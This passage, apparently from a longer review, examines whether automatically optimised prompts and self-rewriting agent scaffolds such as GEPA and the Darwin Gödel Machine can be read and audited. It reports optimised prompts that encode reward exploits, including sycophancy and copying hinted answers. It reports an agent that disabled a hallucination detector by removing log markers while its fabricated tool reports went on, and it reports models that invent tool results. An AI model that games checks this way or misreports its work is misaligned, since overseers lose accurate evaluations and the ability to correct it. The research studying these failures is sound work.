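A prompt does have the practical advantage that a person can read all of it before anyone uses the system, because a GEPA run produces only one. The reasoning is different for every question, so a rare exploit may appear only in samples that nobody reads.

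### Deleting the exploit

A prompt is also much easier to change than a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the passages that would produce the exploit and leave the rest alone. In all three tasks this lowered the reward that GEPA had been raising, made the exploit less frequent, and raised the *true reward*, a separate score for what the researchers wanted. These are the averages for Word Chain:

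| Word Chain prompt | Exploit rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA left it | 47% | 0.39 |
| After deleting the described exploit | 25% | 0.49 |
| After deleting "any loophole", with no description | 43% | 0.41 |

For the last row, the editing model received only a general definition of an exploit. This worked about as well as the specific definition in two of the three tasks, but in the third the model left in sentences such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. An auditor who receives only the system prompt would have the same difficulty. They would also need to know what users ask for, just as the auditor of a robot's safety filter needs to know how often the filter updates.

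Even the specific description did not remove every exploit. One edited Word Chain prompt still describes phrases like "The car" and "Good time" as "acceptable and high-scoring". The task asks for set phrases that mean more than their individual words, which these don't, so the prompt still exploits a lenient grader. The researchers had defined the exploit only as avoiding self-criticism, and the editing model followed their definition. The true reward would not fully reveal the problem either, since half of it comes from the same grader reading the answer without the commentary. But a person who compared the prompt with the task would notice the problem in a minute or so, which is a point in favour of readable text.

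### Shortening the prompt

Prompt optimisers tend to add text. *PrefPO*, which presents a rival optimiser, reports that existing methods produce prompts that are 14.7 times their original length or contain 34% repetitive content. A reader can understand every sentence in such a prompt without knowing which ones matter.

Biddulph and Carroll addressed this with a second search that can only delete text from the prompt. A language model divides the prompt into pieces and proposes five sets of pieces to remove. The program tests each shortened prompt, shows the model the results, and repeats this for 20 rounds. It keeps every version that no other version beats on both length and reward. For each of four of the best prompts, the table gives the shortest version that kept at least 90% of the reward.

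| Prompt | Characters before | Characters after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, answer-checking code | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Hinted MMLU, black square | 664 | 208 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The first prompt originally told the model to work out the factually correct answer whenever a question contained no checking code. The short version leaves this out, and the reward hardly changed, although half of the questions have no hint and reward only correct answers. Qwen evidently answers such questions properly without the instruction. A reader of the long prompt would have thought the instruction caused the model's behaviour on that half of the questions.

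In Word Chain, the deletions included the scoring rules and most of the strategy advice, and the reward rose slightly. The instruction to state "Valid." confidently for each link remained. Across all three tasks, prompts could shrink to less than half their length, keep at least 95% of the reward, and be at least as likely to state the exploit as before.

Shortening a prompt is a form of ablation, but because it removes several pieces together, it can reveal that one of two redundant sentences has to stay. It still shows only that the remaining text is enough for this model on these tasks. It would probably remove a sentence that matters in one case out of a thousand, whether that sentence was a useful precaution or a rare exploit.

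### Exploits that the prompt doesn't mention

The intuition behind the method is that any strategy GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, according to *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), a post about an earlier version of the work. This is true in the sense that only the prompt changes, but a prompt can produce a strategy without describing it.

In a few cases, the editing model removed the main description of an exploit but left traces of it. One prompt called Qwen "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which alone made it copy the answer from the checking code more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led Qwen to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. An early version of Word Chain produced a prompt with two rules, never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. When Qwen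 could not satisfy both, it typically used a weak link and didn't mention that it was weak. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would find such instructions odd. That seems likely for the jargon but less likely for the two rules, since each is reasonable by itself.

A habit that the model already has may not appear in the optimised prompt. In the same early version of Word Chain, the user's message asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, and Qwen rarely criticised itself whatever the system prompt contained. The search did not have to add an instruction, so the exploit was not visible in the prompts. An optimised prompt shows what the search had to change in the model's behaviour to raise the score, much as a weight in OpenAI's rule-based rewards showed how far the helpfulness score needed correcting. A prompt with no visible exploit is therefore weak evidence that the reward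 has no loophole.

The search may also miss what reinforcement learning finds. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained models did, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs. Showing the optimiser examples of a trained model's answers raised the average reward by 0.18 in Word Chain. It had no statistically clear effect in the other tasks, but the test for Targeted Sycophancy compared only 18 runs. The same model followed the prompts in all of these results. A single prompt can also hold only a limited amount, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest that searching over whole agent programs, the subject of the next section, might ease this limit.

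### Do the optimiser's reasons explain the gains?

Unlike the searches in earlier sections, an optimiser that writes in ordinary language records its reasons, noting what went wrong in a batch and how the prompt should change. If these notes explained why the new prompt scores better, the test of reason would be easy to pass.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this for a family of methods that includes ProTeGi, the optimiser in the Promptimizer study. These methods treat written feedback as a gradient, the slope that shows how to change a parameter to reduce an error. A language model comments on how to improve the answers, then on how to improve the prompt, and then rewrites the prompt.

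If the prompt improved because the feedback correctly identified the model's mistakes, false feedback should do harm. Melcer and colleagues ran the process with deliberately wrong answers in the training data. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of problems (expert science, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about liars), with 30 runs for each main set-up. The wrong answers caused no statistically significant loss on any of the three. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was also about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas a model trained by gradients would have memorised them.

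For the science and arithmetic problems, a language model could improve the starting prompt without seeing any examples. Melcer and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit, and rarely from the details of any one question. If so, the notes on particular mistakes mostly lead to advice that would have helped anyway.

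Their tests would usually have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one, and results varied a lot between runs. Most runs also adopted each new prompt without first testing it on validation tasks, a step GEPA always includes. In a small additional test on the arithmetic problems, wrong answers in the validation data did reduce performance. So even if the written feedback adds little, the scores can still help in choosing between prompts.

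In their GEPA experiments, Biddulph and Carroll allowed 1,000 scored runs, with batches of 10 tasks and a validation set of 50. Testing a revision takes 20 runs, plus another 50 if it passes. Validating the starting prompt also takes 50, which leaves room for 13 to 47 revisions. So few comparisons can settle some broad choices, but they can't determine the wording of a 3,500-character prompt. Most of that wording must come from how the optimiser model interprets the examples and tends to write instructions.

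### A false instruction that raises the score

Melcer and colleagues traced one instruction to an unusually successful prompt for the liar puzzles, which involve deciding whether each of three people is telling the truth. According to the prompt, these puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", and the temptation to answer "unknown" is a signal to dig deeper. This is false, because "unknown" is the correct answer for some people in the puzzles.

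In that run, a second language model, the critic, judged the answers and wrote the feedback. In the batch that led to the instruction, Claude had answered "unknown" every time. The critic wrote that all three people in one puzzle were telling the truth, although one person's status could not be determined. The next step turned this into the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the rewriting step put that claim into the prompt as the reason for the instruction. Every step is recorded in plain English.

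The instruction works because Claude answered "unknown" too readily and was usually wrong when it did. When the feedback used the true answers instead of the critic's, the optimiser typically wrote something more accurate, such as advice to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude followed this advice less completely and scored lower. The false sentence compensates for a fault in Claude, much as the efficiency of 0.558 compensated for missing friction.

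Suppose 10 of 100 questions have "unknown" as the right answer, and a model answers "unknown" to those 10 and to 20 others. An instruction that stops it from answering "unknown" makes it miss those 10, but if it then gets 15 of the other 20 right, its score rises by 5. If the team switches to a better model that answers "unknown" to only 12 questions, including the right 10, the same instruction loses 10 and gains at most 2. A reader can understand the instruction but can't tell from its wording that its value depends on a weakness of the old model.

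### Checking what an instruction does

An engineer can test whether a sentence matters by changing it and rerunning the program. Melcer and colleagues divided the puzzle prompt into eight sections and tested it with each one removed, then with each one alone. The section that discourages "unknown" clearly affected accuracy. Removing only that section probably understates the effect of its false claim, because two other sections repeat the claim in similar words. An editor would have to find all three to correct the prompt.

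Biddulph and Carroll's deletions are evidence of the same kind. If a prompt states an exploit and the model uses it, that shows only that the two occur together. If the model uses the exploit less often after someone deletes the passage stating it, the passage was at least part of the cause. In Word Chain, a quarter of the answers still avoided self-criticism after the deletion, so other text or Qwen's own tendencies must explain those.

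A clear instruction can also fail. One kind of hint in Hinted MMLU is a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant has already given the wrong answer. GEPA's prompts told Qwen to repeat that answer, but the user's message included the sentence "Don't anchor on your previous response", and Qwen sometimes followed one instruction and sometimes the other. When the researchers removed the user's sentence, one prompt's average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. Nobody could have predicted this from the system prompt alone. Conflicts like this account for most of the false alarms in Hinted MMLU, where 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely produced the exploit still stated it.

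A commenter on Biddulph's post suggested running the optimiser several times with different random seeds to see how far the prompts agree, much as one might tune a chess program twice to see which values recur. Agreement would be more convincing if the runs also used different optimiser models, because a single model may add the same advice to every prompt whether or not it helps.

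## Agent scaffolds rewritten by automatic search

A prompt is often one part of a larger program. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor. The ordinary program around the model is its *scaffold* (newer papers call it a harness), which decides what to ask the model, which tools it has and what happens to its answers. Here is a small, made-up scaffold for fixing software bugs:

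```
plan = ask(model, "Plan a fix for this bug.", bug)
repeat 5 times:
    try up to 3 times:
        fix = ask(model, "Write the fix.", bug, plan)
        if run_tests(fix) succeeds:
            add fix to the list and stop trying
return the most common fix in the list
```

A search could change only the numbers, 5 and 3, which are easy to understand. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of passing the tests, three attempts succeed 87.5% of the time and four succeed 94% of the time, so an engineer can weigh the gain against the cost of another attempt. A reader also knows that the scaffold calls the model at most 16 times and never returns a fix that failed the tests.

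A search could instead reword the two prompts, as GEPA does. Both guarantees would still hold, although it would be harder to explain why the new wording works.

Fuzzy words stayed in order and barrier filters stayed safe under tuning because the search could not change the code's structure. A search that can rewrite the code could break either guarantee, because the next version might skip the tests. For these agent scaffolds, the only fixed structure is outside the program, in the model, the benchmark and the rules of the search.

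### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with benchmark tests. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. In outline, it repeats these steps 80 times:

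```
pick a parent from the archive of agents
show a second model the parent's code and the log of a failed task
have it describe one general improvement
have the parent make that change to its own code
test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well
add it to the archive if it can still edit code
```

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

```
1 / (1 + e^(-10 * (score - 0.5)))  *  1 / (1 + number of working children)
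```

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. The search can't change this rule, the archive or the models' weights.

In 2025 the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported to software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. A separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, since the search reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench without an archive and 39.7% when it always built on the best agent so far. It reached 39.0% when the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the changes.

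### Reading the best agent

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the starting one in six ways: it rejects empty patches, views parts of files, replaces exact pieces of text, summarises conversations that grow too long, writes several patches and picks the best, and uses earlier attempts as context for later ones. Excluding tests, these changes add about 300 lines across three files, according to the published line counts. The main file grows from 203 lines to 347, which a programmer could read in an afternoon.

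Reading it shows how names can go wrong even in short, commented code. The first change added `max_retries`, set to 3, so that the agent would try again after an invalid patch. The fifth added `num_candidates`, also 3, for the number of valid patches to collect. The loop now begins:

```
while retry_count < max_retries and len(valid_patches) < num_candidates:
```

The retry count goes up after every patch, valid or invalid, so `max_retries` now limits total attempts. An invalid patch uses up an attempt instead of being replaced. An engineer who raises `num_candidates` to 5 will still get at most three patches unless they also raise `max_retries`. Both parameters are set to 3 with no reason given, and no later change in this agent's ancestry tried another value.

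The comments aren't reliable either. According to its comment, the function that shortens long conversations keeps "tool results as is for accuracy", but it keeps only the last two messages and a summary of the rest. In the best Polyglot agent, the editor's insert command puts text one line lower than it reports, so it can't add anything above the first line of an existing file. Both agents had the best scores in their searches despite these faults, because a fault that rarely makes a task fail hardly affects the score.

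The check for invalid patches also reflects the data. It recognises a test file only if the path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends in `_test.py`. That suits Django and Sphinx, the two projects the first 60 SWE-bench tasks come from. In a project laid out differently, the check would treat a patch that changed only `package/tests/test_io.py` as a change to the main code.

### Which changes mattered

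Zhang and colleagues ablated the search but not the finished agent, so they did not measure how much each of the six changes contributed to the 30-point gain. Small effects would also be hard to detect, because a score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

The paper compares two agents that received finer editing tools. The one that could replace an exact piece of text solved 40.5% of its tasks, and the one that could edit by line or by token solved 23.3%. A possible cause is in the second agent's code, which refuses an edit if the file's first three lines become less than 70% similar to what they were, so adding a few lines at the top of a file would often fail. The editing tools may not explain the whole gap, because the better agent's parent could already view parts of files, while the weaker agent started from the original editor. The paper also appears to swap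 the headings of the written requests for these two changes, so even a complete history needs checking against the code.

Better evidence comes from the Polyglot run, which used a different model, o3-mini, to solve the tasks. It produced many of the same features, including text replacement, partial viewing and up to three attempts that build on earlier results. But as with repeated prompt searches, the similarity may only reflect what the optimising models tend to produce, since OpenAI's o1 proposed the changes in both runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them.

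### A perfect score from a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, Claude sometimes made up the results of a tool it had never run, including reports of passing tests. The team scored new agents on how well they avoided this, using a detector that relied on markers in the agents' logs. The team told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from them.

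One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers the detector depended on, so the false reports continued undetected. The next best agent scored 1.67 and had made some real progress, for example by deleting false tool results from the text.

Sakana AI, which co-developed the method, says in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the stored history of changes let the team catch this quickly. With that history, the team had only two changes to examine and could see exactly which lines had disabled the check. Two versions of a neural network, by contrast, may differ in billions of numbers with nothing to indicate which difference matters.

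The history was useful because the readers knew how the detector worked. A comment beside the change accurately describes it as a more structured way of recording tool use. A reviewer who didn't know that the score depended on the old format would probably have approved the change. Sakana AI calls this case easy to detect and wants more work on preventing such cheating.

One precaution is to protect the evaluation from the search. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) tested this on a task that rewards faster code. The system finished its 100 rounds without gaming the score when it had a protected evaluation and a structured record of the search, but two of three runs without them gamed the score and produced no valid result. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes preliminary work in which the evaluators instead evolve along with the agents. Someone reading such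 a system's history would also need the evaluator's history, because a change that scored high in one generation might score low in the next.

### Short programs with misleading names

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, kept more of the structure fixed. GPT-4, which stays unchanged, writes a single function that takes a task and returns an answer, using a framework of fewer than 100 lines. They argue that readable code makes debugging easier and agents safer.

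Their best program for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, is about 65 lines long. It prompts GPT-3.5 for five solutions and keeps those that solve at least one example. It then collects comments on each from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revises each solution three times, and makes a final choice. A reader can work out that this takes at most 41 calls to the model (5 + 5 × 7 + 1).

The program combines the comments into "structured feedback" by splitting them into words, dropping the repeats and joining the remaining words in no particular order. "Flip the grid, then rotate the grid" might become "rotate grid, the Flip then grid", which loses the order of the steps. This is meant to avoid redundancy, according to a code comment. The program still scored 13.7% with GPT-3.5, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. Hu and colleagues report no version with the comments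 left intact, so the scrambling may have lowered the score while the many extra attempts raised it by more.

The names of whole programs can mislead too. Two of the three best agents for written mathematics problems are called "multimodal", a term for systems that handle images or sound as well as text. Hu and colleagues replaced one generated name because it was confusing.

### Moving a scaffold to another model

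A scaffold that captures good working practice should help most models, but one that compensates for a particular model's weakness, like the false instruction that helped Claude on logic puzzles, may not. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results include examples of both.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
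| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench figures support this, but on Polyglot the new scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points and each Claude model's by hardly more than 1. Most of the scaffold's benefit on Polyglot seems to come from making up for something o3-mini did badly, and a reader can't tell from the code what that was.

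In Hu and colleagues' work, switching models changed which program was best. With Claude Sonnet, the program with the scrambled feedback scored 38.7%, about the same as the best hand-designed agent at 39.3%. A program with simpler feedback, which had come third with GPT-3.5, scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and refining answers and so needed the more complex arrangement. That explanation gives a later engineer a reason to remove the extra code when a better model arrives.

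Newer scaffolds also transfer unevenly. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score from 51.8% to 61.0% on 500 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.0% to 73.8%. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved several scaffolds from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Haiku 4.5. With Haiku, the hand-written default scored 30.0%, two automatically optimised scaffolds scored 30.2% and 31.4%, and AutoSaddler's own scored 35.6%.

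### Successors in 2026

Scores have risen a long way since 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a successor that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3% of Polyglot with a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Newer models probably account for part of the rise, but the search methods have also changed. Earlier methods generally examined one failure at a time, while *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases changes on several runs at once, including runs by agents from other branches of the archive, so the reason for a change is spread over several logs.

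Some newer systems have even less fixed structure. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so nobody can review the rewritten tools beforehand.

Other work limits how much code the search can add. *RRSI* (2026) rejects added code that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify it and later prunes code that has stopped being useful, much as Stockfish's developers test simplifications. In an ablation, removing either of its two groups of restrictions raised the score on the tasks used in the search but lowered it on others. The method also produced the lightest of the evolved scaffolds in the comparison, so the restrictions that helped the scaffold work on other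 tasks also left less code to read.

Ablations of finished systems still mostly remove large components. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.1 for the full system. The score fell to 79.5 without a map of the workflow, to 77.3 without the memory of past episodes, and to 73.4 when a generic procedure replaced the rules for updating both. An engineer can conclude that the memory is worth keeping, but can't tell which of its lessons are useful or wrong.

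### Open code around an opaque model

Scaffolds are arguably a readable form of AI because their code and version history stay open to inspection however a search produced them. A reader can find every fault described above in the published code without special tools. The scaffold can also matter a great deal to performance. In an ablation in *HarnessForge* (2026), not tailoring the scaffold lowered scores by 5 to 6 points by the third round, while not adapting the model lowered them by about 3.

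Sceptics can reply that the code only arranges calls to a model that nobody can read. A trace of the best SWE-bench agent shows that it wrote three patches and chose the second, but not why the model wrote that patch. If the patches tie on their test scores, the agent makes another model call to choose between them. The same code raised o3-mini's score by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 40, a difference that nobody would have predicted from reading the code.

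They can also doubt that people will read the code at all. Zhang and colleagues inspected their agents' changes by hand, looking for harmful behaviour and solutions copied from the hidden tests, and found neither on the main benchmarks. Manual inspection was feasible because each run made only 80 short changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand. A reviewer looking for sabotage may also not notice that `num_candidates` has stopped working.

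A reviewer can read the code of the small scaffold at the start of this section and know what the program can never do, because the model can only supply text for the program to test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents give the model a command line, so it can run almost any command, whatever the rest of the scaffold contains. The firm limits on those agents come from the isolated environment and time limits that the researchers set up, so a reviewer has to inspect those too.
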